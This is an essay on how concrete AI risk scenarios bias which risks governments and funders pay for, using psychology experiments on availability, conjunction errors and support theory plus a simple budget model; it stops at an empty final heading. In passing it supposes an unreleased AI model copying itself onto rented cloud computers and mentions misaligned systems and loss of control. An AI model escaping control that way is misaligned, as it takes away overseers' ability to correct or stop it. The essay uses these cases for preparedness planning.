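# How concrete scenarios shape which AI risks get funded

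## What scenarios are for and how they could distort spending

A scenario describes a sequence of events that could happen, and is meant for planning, not prediction. Military planners, civil servants and businesses have used scenarios for more than half a century. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies now use them to think about what could go wrong with AI, and they also decide which of those risks to fund. It is hard to keep the scenarios from influencing the funding decisions. An official who has just worked through an attack on a water company has some idea what to buy to protect against it, but one who has only heard that AI may weaken people's control over their institutions has little idea what to spend money on.

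Scenarios vary widely in scope. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible future worlds, from "Slow Burn", where AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems (those that pursue goals their makers did not intend) pose severe risks. A threat model is a narrower account of how a harm would come about, including its cause, the steps and the damage. Security engineers usually use the term for accounts that involve an attacker, as do Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks have no clear one. The wider sense,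 which doesn't require an attacker, is more useful for comparing risks because it covers both a hacker's plan and a slow social change.

### Why institutions plan with scenarios

Insurers set fire premiums using records of past fires, but there are no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened. Touzet and colleagues trace much of the uncertainty about advanced AI to this lack of historical data, and much of the rest to how developers make the systems. Developers fit billions of internal values to data instead of designing each part, so they have no blueprint showing how a system will behave.

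Kahn (1967) faced the same problem in *The Use of Scenarios* when considering how wars might start and escalate. He proposed scenarios as artificial case histories that partly make up for the shortage of real ones. He also saw a practical benefit in being specific. An analyst facing a thousand possible sets of details studies none of them, because no single set seems worth studying. Working through even a few arbitrary cases is better.

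Officials also need something definite to plan against. The UK government plans around a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), that means a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. Planners can then work out how many generators they would need. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to AI. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Planners can try to work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power would let it order a shutdown, without first agreeing on how likely the episode is.

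Scenarios help only with the possibilities they describe. Kahn conceded that they may do "little or nothing" for the possibilities they leave out, and some possibilities are much easier to describe than others.

### Event risks and diffuse risks

An event risk would appear as an incident with a date, such as an attack or an accident. AI-assisted cyberattacks are a clear example. On 24 November 2026, the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre's notice *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* announced the country's first confirmed attacks with the help of an AI agent, meaning software that carries out many steps by itself. Two days later, the centre's director put the count at five. Four had succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, with no major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*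 (2026).

Incidents like these have victims and dates, so people can count them. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 5 reported attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Its makers warn that they count published reports, so some of the rise may reflect closer attention. Even so, recorded cases of this risk are becoming less scarce. The risk also fits the forms that emergency planners use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes an entry in the 2026 register in which an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and releases destructive malware, and recovery takes several months. The government puts the likelihood at 5 to 25% and rates the impact "moderate", which covers up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

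A diffuse risk is one whose harm builds up through many small steps by many actors, with no single incident to point to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe one such risk, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human work those institutions depend on. For example, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens.

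Chin compares the two kinds of harm. In the cyberattack, someone intends the damage, and the path from cause to harm is fairly direct. Planners can limit what the model can do, strengthen defences, or prepare to contain the results. The gradual harm can arise without anyone intending it, from many actors connected by feedback loops. It also comes from something people want, AI that is good at a wide range of work, so most of the remedies have to come later, in how society absorbs that AI.

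The line between event and diffuse risks is not sharp. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share indices collapsed and rebounded within half an hour. The crash was a single event, but trading firms had spent years handing their business to algorithms before it. AI also falls on both sides of the line. The UK government lists AI's evolving impact as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, but treats cyberattacks, which AI makes faster and cheaper, as "acute" risks that need an emergency response.

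### Four points where a scenario can change a budget

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assumes that resources and public attention are limited, so people have to make trade-offs between AI risks. A scenario can affect these trade-offs by changing which risks are considered, how probable each one seems, how much people feel it matters, and which capabilities the plan calls for.

A risk cannot compete for money unless it is on the list of risks under consideration. Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment behind the UK's national risk register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Other risks are kept on a different list. According to a minister's written answer, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system are in a separate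 AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This is far from neglect, but emergency planners who work from the national register may never see those scenarios there.

Scenarios could also distort judgments of probability. People tend to rate an event as likelier when examples of it come easily to mind, which psychologists call availability. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts*, argue that availability could lead AI developers and policymakers to plan for whichever harms occur to them first. Their review applies general psychology to AI and does not test anyone who controls a budget. Availability could still affect spending, because the Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its five worlds, so a department dividing money among them must supply its own. Touzet and colleagues argue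 that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs.

Two people can agree on how likely a harm is and how many people it would kill, but differ on how much they would pay to prevent it. Fear or anger at the imagined cause may explain the difference. The scoring method can also skew priorities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* ranks risks by urgency and potential consequences, and it rates harms as more urgent when they occur more often or spread faster. Harms that build up slowly therefore tend to score low on urgency, however large they eventually become.

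The scenario also determines what the money buys. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of the fifteen US National Planning Scenarios, which officials used to draw up a national list of emergency capabilities. Twelve of the scenarios concerned terrorism, and the capability list was skewed towards it too. Even a plan for the right risk can get the details wrong. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as happened with COVID-19.

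### A simple model of distortion

Distortion is a gap between the actual division of money among risks and the division that would reduce expected harm most. A model with two risks gives some idea of how large the damage could be. Risk 1 has probability p₁ and would cause a loss L₁, so its expected loss is p₁L₁; risk 2 has an expected loss of p₂L₂. Spending an amount b on a risk leaves a fraction exp(−kb) of its expected loss, where k measures how well the money works. Planners have a fixed budget B and want to minimise

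p₁L₁ exp(−kb₁) + p₂L₂ exp(−kb₂), where b₁ + b₂ = B.

The best division is the one at which a little more money would do equal good on either side. If some money goes to both risks, that condition gives

b₁ − b₂ = ln(p₁L₁ / p₂L₂) / k.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of any real risk. Each expected loss is 1, the budget is 10 and k is 0.2, so each unit of money removes about 18% of whatever loss remains. The planners split the budget according to their beliefs, and the table shows the loss that actually remains.

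| What the planners believe | Split of the budget | Loss that remains | Compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both risks at their true size | 5 / 5 | 0.736 | – |
| One risk twice as probable as it is | 6.7 / 3.3 | 0.780 | 6% worse |
| One risk four times as probable as it is | 8.5 / 1.5 | 0.920 | 25% worse |
| Only one risk exists | 10 / 0 | 1.135 | 54% worse |

Doubling the perceived probability of one risk does little damage, because the extra money still does some good and the other risk still gets a third of the budget. Leaving a risk off the list does far more damage, because the first units of spending on any risk do the most good and the omitted risk gets none of them. Inflated probability and inflated concern have the same effect in the model, since only the product of p and L enters the formula.

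Exaggerating one risk can, however, do as much harm as omitting the other. Once planners overrate a risk by a factor of about 7.4, they give it the whole budget, just as if they had never listed the other. Errors of that size are easy to imagine for AI, where, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, expert timelines disagree by orders of magnitude. If the omitted risk is less than about a seventh the size of the other, the best split gives it nothing anyway, so omitting it does no harm.

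Planners can also split the money correctly but buy the wrong capabilities. Suppose they divide it evenly, as they should, but what they buy against one risk suits only one version of that risk and works half as well. The remaining loss rises to 0.974, 32% higher than in the best case. Strictly speaking, this is not distortion, because the split is correct, but it raises the loss more than doubling a probability does.

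The model leaves out several things, some of which could reverse its main result. It assumes that money works equally well on both risks, but Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. If spending on one risk were only a tenth as effective as on the other, with k at 0.02, the best split would be 10/0, and ignoring that risk would be right. Nobody knows k with much confidence either. A small sum spent on research might show whether it is nearer 0.02 or 0.2, but the model doesn't include the value of that information.

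Some spending helps against both risks, which makes every mistake in the table less harmful. The UK government keeps stockpiles and expert response teams for the consequences that many emergencies share. In a pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, broad measures such as mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. However, they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and put little weight on the exact order.

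Their study also suggests that doing without probabilities would not solve the problem of omitted risks. They rate each capability against a wide library of scenarios and weight every scenario equally because they distrust likelihood estimates for AI. A risk with no scenario in the library therefore gets zero weight, and they acknowledge that the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting.

### Competing views of the effect on budgets

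People disagree about whether scenarios affect spending and, if so, in which direction. One view is that vivid scenarios distort priorities because planners fund what they can picture. Kulveit and colleagues lend this some support when they write that two kinds of scenario, deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover by AI, have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. But that is their reading of the field, not a count of money, and a lopsided division would be correct if those two dangers were the largest or the easiest to reduce. A second view is that scenarios correct a neglect that would otherwise exist. Davies and Roy-Stang note that nobody can recall an event that ended humanity, so judgement from memory would rate such a risk too low, and the Government Office for Science offers its scenarios partly as a way to expose blind spots. A third view is that scenarios have little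 effect on budgets. Mengesha and colleagues find that AI scenarios "stay underused" because nothing turns them into statements of what a government must be able to do. If they are right, a scenario's effect on spending depends less on how gripping it is than on whether an official procedure connects it to a purchase.

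## How imagining an event changes its judged probability

A scenario can distort a budget through judged probability only if describing an event makes people think it is more likely. The usual reason for expecting this is availability, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced in *Availability* as the shortcut of judging how common an event is by how easily it comes to mind. The shortcut is sensible because common events are usually easier to remember or imagine than rare ones. But ease also depends on things that have little to do with frequency, such as how dramatic an event was or whether someone has just seen a film about it, and these bias the estimate in predictable ways.

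In one test, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K and four other letters appear more often at the start of a word or in third place. All five are more common in third place. A typical English text has about twice as many words with K in third place as words that start with K, but words that start with K are easier to think of. Of the 152 people, 105 thought that most of the letters were more common at the start, and the median guess for each letter was a ratio of two to one in favor of the start. Paying people for accuracy made no difference in another version of the test.

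The same thing happened when people had to construct examples instead of remembering them. In one test, people saw two grids of crosses, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two, and estimated how many paths led from top to bottom through one cross in each row. Both grids have 512 paths (8³ and 2⁹), but 46 of 54 people thought the first had more, and the median estimates were 40 for the first and 18 for the second. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was partly because shorter paths are easier to visualise. Diffuse risks also involve many steps, so people may underestimate them for the same reason, but counting paths is very different from judging the future of a country's institutions.

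### Events with no track record

All of those questions had a correct answer that someone could find by counting. Tversky and Kahneman thought that when an event seems too unusual to judge from history, people try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event, and treat the difficulty of doing so as a clue to its probability. The event seems "impossible or highly unlikely" if they cannot find a reasonable story, and probable if they find many stories or a single gripping one.

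Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that when an outcome depends on several interacting factors, people consider only the simplest stories, in which most things stay as they are. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires the economy, culture and the state to change together, each affecting the others, so few people would imagine it unprompted. An attack on a water company is a simpler story because it requires little more than an attacker and a target.

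A compelling scenario may also make it harder to think of others, particularly ones that end differently. If so, a team that has just worked through a cyberattack scenario could struggle to think of a harm that isn't an attack. Tversky and Kahneman cite some evidence from people who make real decisions. In a 1962 study of flood plains, Kates found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought they should worry about. The rest of this part of the paper is openly speculative, and none of the paper's ten experiments tests it.

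### Asking people to imagine an event

Later psychologists asked people to imagine an event and then judge how likely it was. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Because both groups imagined a winner, the difference between them doesn't show how much imagining changed either group's estimate.

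In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but what students imagined made no difference to their forecasts of the team's record.

Carroll also asked some students to explain how the outcome would come about. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people draw causal connections as they explain. In both experiments, explaining the outcome had no effect beyond that of imagining it. A threat model consists mostly of causal connections, but its effect on judged probability may come more from the picture it creates than from its reasoning. This might not hold for an unfamiliar risk, because the students already knew how elections work and didn't need an explanation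 to picture one.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter studied imagined personal events in 1982. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues summarise the results in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, reprinted from 1985). People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. The cable result is the closest to a budget decision because people spent money. However, they had imagined something pleasant, so wanting cable more would explain the purchase equally well as a change in judged probability.

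Repeatedly imagining events makes some of them seem more plausible but not others. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, asked 30 students to list people, places and objects they knew, and combined these at random so that the students had to invent new scenes. Each student imagined 90 scenes that might happen within five years, 30 pleasant, 30 unpleasant and 30 neutral. The next day they imagined half of the scenes three more times. After a ten-minute break, they imagined all 90 again and rated how plausible each was, from 1 to 5.

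| Kind of scene | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The change for neutral scenes was small enough to be due to chance. The emotional scenes seemed less plausible than the neutral ones at first, and repetition made them seem about equally plausible. If the same thing happens in government, a frightening attack that comes up in one briefing after another will gradually seem less unreal. A diffuse risk that officials see as employment and tax figures may not seem any more plausible with repetition.

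### When the event is hard to picture

The participants in those experiments could mostly picture what the researchers asked them to. Sherman and colleagues tested what happens when people try and fail, using a disease with symptoms that were either easy or hard to picture. Imagining the disease made people think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely when they were hard to picture.

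"Lower" could mean lower than the estimates of people who found the task easy, or lower even than those of people who never tried it. If only the first is true, asking officials to imagine a diffuse risk would do little to make them take it seriously, but it would do no harm. If the second is true, the exercise could backfire, because officials who struggled would take their difficulty as a sign that the risk was remote. The paper's title favours the second reading, as does Tversky and Kahneman's account, in which people judge an event less likely when they can't think of a story that leads to it.

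However, one experiment on a disease is limited evidence about how people judge AI risks. Everyone has been ill and knows roughly what a symptom is, even if a particular one is hard to picture. An official who tries to imagine a government slowly becoming less answerable to its citizens might picture something easier, such as a coup, and judge how likely that is instead.

### How memories supply the picture

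*Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory of why some new risks are easier to imagine than others. It starts from surveys of 4,525 Americans in 2020 about the risk of dying from COVID-19, which was then new. On average, respondents thought that 8.6% of infected people would die, while scientists estimated about 0.68%. Respondents who had recently been in hospital for a reason other than COVID-19 said 11.8%, compared with 7.9% for everyone else. Adults under about 30 put their own risk of dying if infected at 8% on average, and people over about 70 put theirs at 3.6%, although the actual risk was far greater for older people.

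Bordalo and colleagues explain these results with a model that has two steps. First, memories compete to come to mind. The chance that a person recalls a particular memory e is its similarity to the event, S(e), divided by the total similarity of all the person's memories. Second, the person uses that memory as material for picturing the event. The attempt succeeds with probability σ(e), which is higher for memories that resemble the event more closely. The probability that the person judges from experience is then

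Σ S(e)σ(e) / Σ S(e),

where both sums run over all the memories. People sometimes recall a statistic instead, so the average judgment in a population is a weighted mix of the statistic and this figure.

In the following example, which uses made-up numbers, someone with three memories is judging the chance of a severe cyberattack, and σ is half of S.

| Memory | Similarity | Chance of recall | Chance it produces a picture | Contribution to the estimate |
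|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card details | 0.6 | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| A power cut | 0.3 | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| Moving house | 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

The estimate is 23%, but it falls to 14% if the same person has ten more memories that resemble a cyberattack as little as moving house does. These extra memories supply hardly any material for imagining an attack, and they make the useful memories harder to recall. Bordalo and colleagues call this interference, and they think it explains why older people, who have more memories of other things, worried less about COVID-19.

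Next, suppose the person with three memories considers a gradual loss of human influence over institutions, and each memory has a similarity of only 0.02. Something still comes to mind, because recall depends on relative similarity. But it has just a 1% chance of producing a picture, so the estimate is 1%. (At a similarity of exactly zero the formula divides zero by zero, so strictly speaking the model has no answer for a risk that resembles nothing at all.)

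An estimate of 1% would still be ten times too high if the true chance were one in a thousand. In the model, people overestimate any risk that is rare enough, because unrelated memories help them picture it. The model also predicts that if two new risks are equally probable and people have no statistics for either, they will rate the one that looks more like their past as likelier. In the previous section's two-risk budget model, a gap much smaller than 23 to 1 was enough to send all the money to one risk. Good statistics would narrow the gap, but they don't exist for many AI risks.

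Bordalo and colleagues tested the model in 2023 by asking 3,000 people online how likely they were to suffer significantly from a major cyberattack in the United States within five years. Before answering, three groups said whether they had been through a particular bad experience, and those who had then described it. A fourth group skipped this step. The table covers only people who passed a numeracy check and, in the first three groups, had lived through the experience. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary between people.

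| Experience | Rated similarity to a cyberattack (1 to 7) | Effect of a reminder | Effect of having had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft or a data breach | 5.95 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Money troubles | 3.22 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Losing a loved one to illness | 1.95 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Neither figure for bereavement is distinguishable from zero, and the effect of a reminder about money is borderline. Otherwise the order matches the model's prediction. Bereavement did raise the estimates of people who saw it as relatively similar to a cyberattack, so the effect depends on perceived similarity. The right-hand column compares people with different life experiences, who may also differ in other ways, but the researchers assigned the reminders at random.

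The results help explain why people readily take a cyberattack seriously. About 70% of participants had experienced identity theft or something close to it, and a short reminder was enough to make them use that memory. It is hard to think of an equally common experience that resembles gradual disempowerment. Losing a job to a machine resembles one part of it, and dealing with an official who cannot explain a computer's decision resembles another, but neither shows how the parts fit together.

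The evidence for interference is much weaker than the evidence that similar memories make a new risk seem more likely. If interference occurs, people who had just recalled a very similar experience should have relied less on their other memories. The whole sample showed an effect in that direction, but it could easily have been chance (p = 0.21). The effect was clear only among people who gave high answers to a question about snowfall in US cities, which the researchers treat as a sign of relying on experience. It is still plausible that working through one scenario keeps people from imagining others.

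### Two experiments that found no effect

Two Norwegian experiments by the same researchers did not find that imagining an event makes it seem riskier. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data in both experiments, which makes it harder to search for a positive result afterwards.

For *A Terrible Future*, Bø and Wolff (2019) recruited 277 students and members of the public. One group imagined sitting in a restaurant abroad and hearing explosions and gunfire nearby. Another thought of examples of terrorist attacks in general terms, and a control group did neither. The group that imagined the restaurant reported much more vivid thoughts than the group that thought in general terms, but rated the risk of terrorism at 2.67 out of 7, almost the same as the control group's 2.64. The group that thought in general terms gave the highest rating, 3.05, though the differences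 between groups were not statistically significant. Bø and Wolff suggested that news coverage had already made terrorism so easy to picture that imagining it again had no further effect.

*I Can See Clearly Now* (Bø and Wolff, 2020) examined a less vivid subject, climate change. In a pilot survey, tourists in Bergen who found its consequences easier to imagine also thought them more probable. The correlation was 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That fits the availability heuristic, but people may also find it easier to imagine something they already expect. In the main experiment, 170 students either imagined personal episodes, such as driving into a flood, or thought about climate change in general terms. Again, imagining the episodes made no difference to perceived risk.

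The climate result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers asked how risky it would be *if* the students experienced more floods. That question assumes the floods happen, so the students' answers could depend little on how likely they thought floods were. Imagining the events also raised vividness by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. And the students found the events meant to be difficult to imagine no harder than the easy ones, so the experiment could not test the effect that Sherman and colleagues reported. The terrorism experiment is harder to dismiss because the imagining clearly worked, but its questions about "risk" also mix probability with severity.

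If Bø and Wolff are right about terrorism, one more scenario may barely change the judged probability of a familiar danger. AI-assisted cyberattacks are becoming familiar now that real ones appear in the news. Scenarios would then have the most effect on events that people could easily picture but haven't yet. Many diffuse risks are hard to picture, so scenarios might have little effect on their judged probability even though they are unfamiliar.

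### Ease or content

Psychologists disagree about whether people who judge in this way rely on the feeling of ease or on what comes to mind, such as how many examples there are and how convincing they look. Tversky and Kahneman defined availability as ease, but in two of their studies they measured it by the number of examples people produced. Ease and number usually go together, since someone who finds it easy to think of cyberattacks will also think of more of them.

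The later experiments don't separate ease of imagining from content either. Symptoms that are easy to picture also differ in content from those that are hard to picture. Szpunar and Schacter point out that earlier researchers had attributed the effect of repetition to ease without showing it. In their own data, the students whose emotional scenes gained most in plausibility also tended to report the largest gains in ease (a correlation of 0.42), detail (0.38) and emotional arousal (0.59). They had only 30 students and did not control each factor separately, so they could not say which one was responsible. In the model by Bordalo and colleagues, content matters most, because a memory helps people picture an event only if it resembles that event.

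One way to test whether ease or content matters more is to ask some people for three ways that a risk could unfold and others for twelve. The second group produces more material but finds it harder to do. They should judge the risk less likely than the first group does if ease matters more, and more likely if content does. If ease matters more, a workshop on a diffuse risk that makes a team struggle to think of a twelfth pathway could persuade them that there is nothing to worry about. Giving them three clear pathways would avoid the problem. Separate experiments test how the amount of detail in a written scenario affects its judged probability.

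### From students to officials

Many participants in these experiments were students, and most of the events were things that might happen to them personally. An official assessing a national risk is judging what might happen to millions of other people, usually with colleagues, written evidence and a form to fill in. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that they knew of no reason to think experts such as stockbrokers or political analysts were less prone to these biases, though they did not test any. Paying participants did not improve their answers about letters, which suggests that trying harder is not enough.

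Knowing the right statistic might stop imagination from affecting a person's estimate. In the model by Bordalo and colleagues, a person who recalls and uses an accurate figure doesn't draw on other memories. An official who knows the flood records could therefore estimate flood risk well but still rely on whatever comes to mind when estimating the risk of losing control of AI.

The experiments also provide little evidence of how long the effect lasts. The students in Szpunar and Schacter's study rated each scene immediately after imagining it, and the people in the cyberattack study gave their estimates soon after the reminder. A government may settle its budget months after a briefing, when officials have read about many other risks.

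## How detail and lists change judged probability

A scenario usually describes a cause, several steps and a result, and it often appears in a list of risks. Each added step makes the scenario less likely, because one more thing has to happen, yet people often judge the longer version more likely. People also judge a possibility more likely when a list names it than when it is part of "everything else".

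### The conjunction rule

The probability that events A and B both happen is never higher than the probability that A happens, because A happens whenever both do. People who judge the combination more likely than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. The great majority of people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. When the researchers left out the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly. Being a feminist fits the description and being a bank teller doesn't, so adding feminism makes the combination sound more like Linda.

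A plausible cause can mislead people in the same way. Of 115 students, 58% thought that a man chosen at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% of another group made this error when the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, so that age could not explain the heart attack.

### What happened when forecasters read a scenario

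Scenarios are full of causes. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The table gives their answers, along with results for two similar questions. (The averages are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average.)

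| Outcome in 1983 | Who answered | Outcome alone | Added cause | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended | Forecasters | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Students | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

The forecasters who read about Poland gave an estimate more than three times as high as those who didn't, even though the event they were judging had to be less likely. In the budget model from the first section, planners who overrated one of two equal risks by that factor would leave 19% more loss than planners who judged both correctly.

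Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Officials usually see only one version too. A department briefed on an attack through a compromised supplier doesn't also get a briefing on just "a serious attack", so it can't compare its reactions to the two.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely the outcome would be if the cause happened, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of both happening. They think the oil effect was smaller because anyone who imagines a large fall in oil use will think of higher prices without a reminder. In other problems they posed, mentioning a motive made a crime seem more likely when the motive explained the crime, was fairly likely in itself and did not come to mind immediately.

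Few officials know how an AI system might come to pursue the wrong goal, so learning this from a threat model could raise their estimates more than explaining a familiar kind of election raised those of Carroll's students. Some of that increase would be justified, because learning of a real mechanism is evidence about the risk. The mistake is to judge the mechanism and the harm together more likely than the harm alone.

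The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that errors like these disappear if the questions ask about frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman also found that some wordings made the errors rarer, but asking for a percentage was not enough to prevent them. When they asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second. Frequencies are also hard to use for a new AI risk. A health survey covers many men, but a forecast for 1983 concerns a single year, and an official has no set of similar countries in which to count how often people lost control of their institutions.

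### One likely story and many unlikely routes

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 once the steps before it have happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

Now suppose that ten other routes also lead to serious harm. Nobody has described them, each has a probability of only 0.05, and they are independent of one another. The probability that at least one of them happens is

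1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

Harm is more likely to come through one of the undescribed routes than through the story, but it may not feel that way. Each step of the story is likely, while each of the ten routes is unlikely, and a planner who ignored anything below 10% would discard them all. Tversky and Kahneman warned that using scenarios to estimate probabilities makes an outcome reached by a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome with many unlikely causes, such as a careful plan going wrong somewhere.

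Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found a closely related mistake. People very often judged "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, which is impossible. Their answers suggested that they were averaging the two likelihoods. Someone who averaged in the example above would put the story at 0.8 and the ten routes at 0.05, judging the story 16 times as likely when it is actually less likely.

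Averaging cannot fully explain how people judge combined events, because an average always lies between the figures that go into it. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner trying to beat four minutes for the mile. Almost half thought he was more likely to run a fast second half and beat four minutes than to do either one. Causal connections between events seem to raise the judged probability of the combination beyond what averaging would give.

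The figure of 0.40 also assumes that the routes are independent. If all ten always occur together, the total probability is just 0.05. Someone who argues that many small dangers add up to a large one therefore needs to say how far they overlap.

The example also doesn't show that diffuse risks are more likely than event risks, because the undescribed routes could all be attacks. Gradual disempowerment also depends on several changes all happening, and a well-written account could make it seem more likely than it is. Similarly, the exact sequence of events in *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 story about AI overtaking human experts, must be less likely than the overtaking itself. Kahn's defence of arbitrary detail still holds, because he wanted analysts to have a case to work on, but they go wrong when they treat the persuasiveness of that case as a measure of the whole risk.

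### Why naming the parts raises the total

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such errors by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

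"Unpacking" means replacing a broad description with a list of its parts. The important assumption is that the parts together usually have more support than the broad description, because people reading the list remember things they had overlooked or pay more attention to things they already knew.

Suppose a committee is judging whether the next serious AI incident will be a cyberattack or something else. The support figures are made up.

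| How the options appear | Support for a cyberattack | Support for anything else | Judged chance of a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A cyberattack" or "anything else" | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Cyberattack split into water, hospitals and other targets | 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5 | 2 | 69% |
| "Anything else" split into three named possibilities | 3 | 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 3.5 | 46% |

The committee has the same information from one row to the next, but the way the list is written can change its answer by 23 percentage points. People assign less probability to the residual category ("everything else") whenever the other categories are split up but it is left whole.

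The formula also predicts when probabilities will add up to more than 100%. With only two options, the total is always 100% because both fractions have the same denominator. But suppose there are three options, each with a support of 3, and a different person judges each one. Each person compares one named option with a vague "not this one". If the two unnamed options have a combined support of 4 instead of 6, each person answers 3/7, or 43%, and the three answers total 129%.

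Doctors mistakenly judge the same set of diagnoses more likely when more of them are named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors a short account of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had three more named diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave 50% to "none of the above", while those with the long list gave a total of 69% to the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. Doctors gave gastroenteritis 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

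The doctors with the short list may have forgotten some diagnoses. Forgetting cannot explain a second experiment, in which 52 experienced physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live between one and ten years, or live more than ten years. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% when they should add up to 100%.

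The physicians may have taken the question as a hint, assuming that nobody would ask about an outcome unless it was fairly likely. Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, partly because the physicians knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes. Also, when medical students judged either the patient's survival in hospital or his death there, the averages were 78% and 21%. These add up to 99%, whereas a hint should have raised both averages and pushed the total above 100%.

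Unpacking changed decisions as well as estimates. The researchers described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students and said that many diagnoses were possible. When the description named only sinusitis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four other conditions. The patient was the same in both versions, and any of the students could have listed those conditions themselves. Recommending a scan is closer to a budget decision than rating a probability is, though a scan costs far less than a government programme and the students were not paying for it.

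### Missing branches

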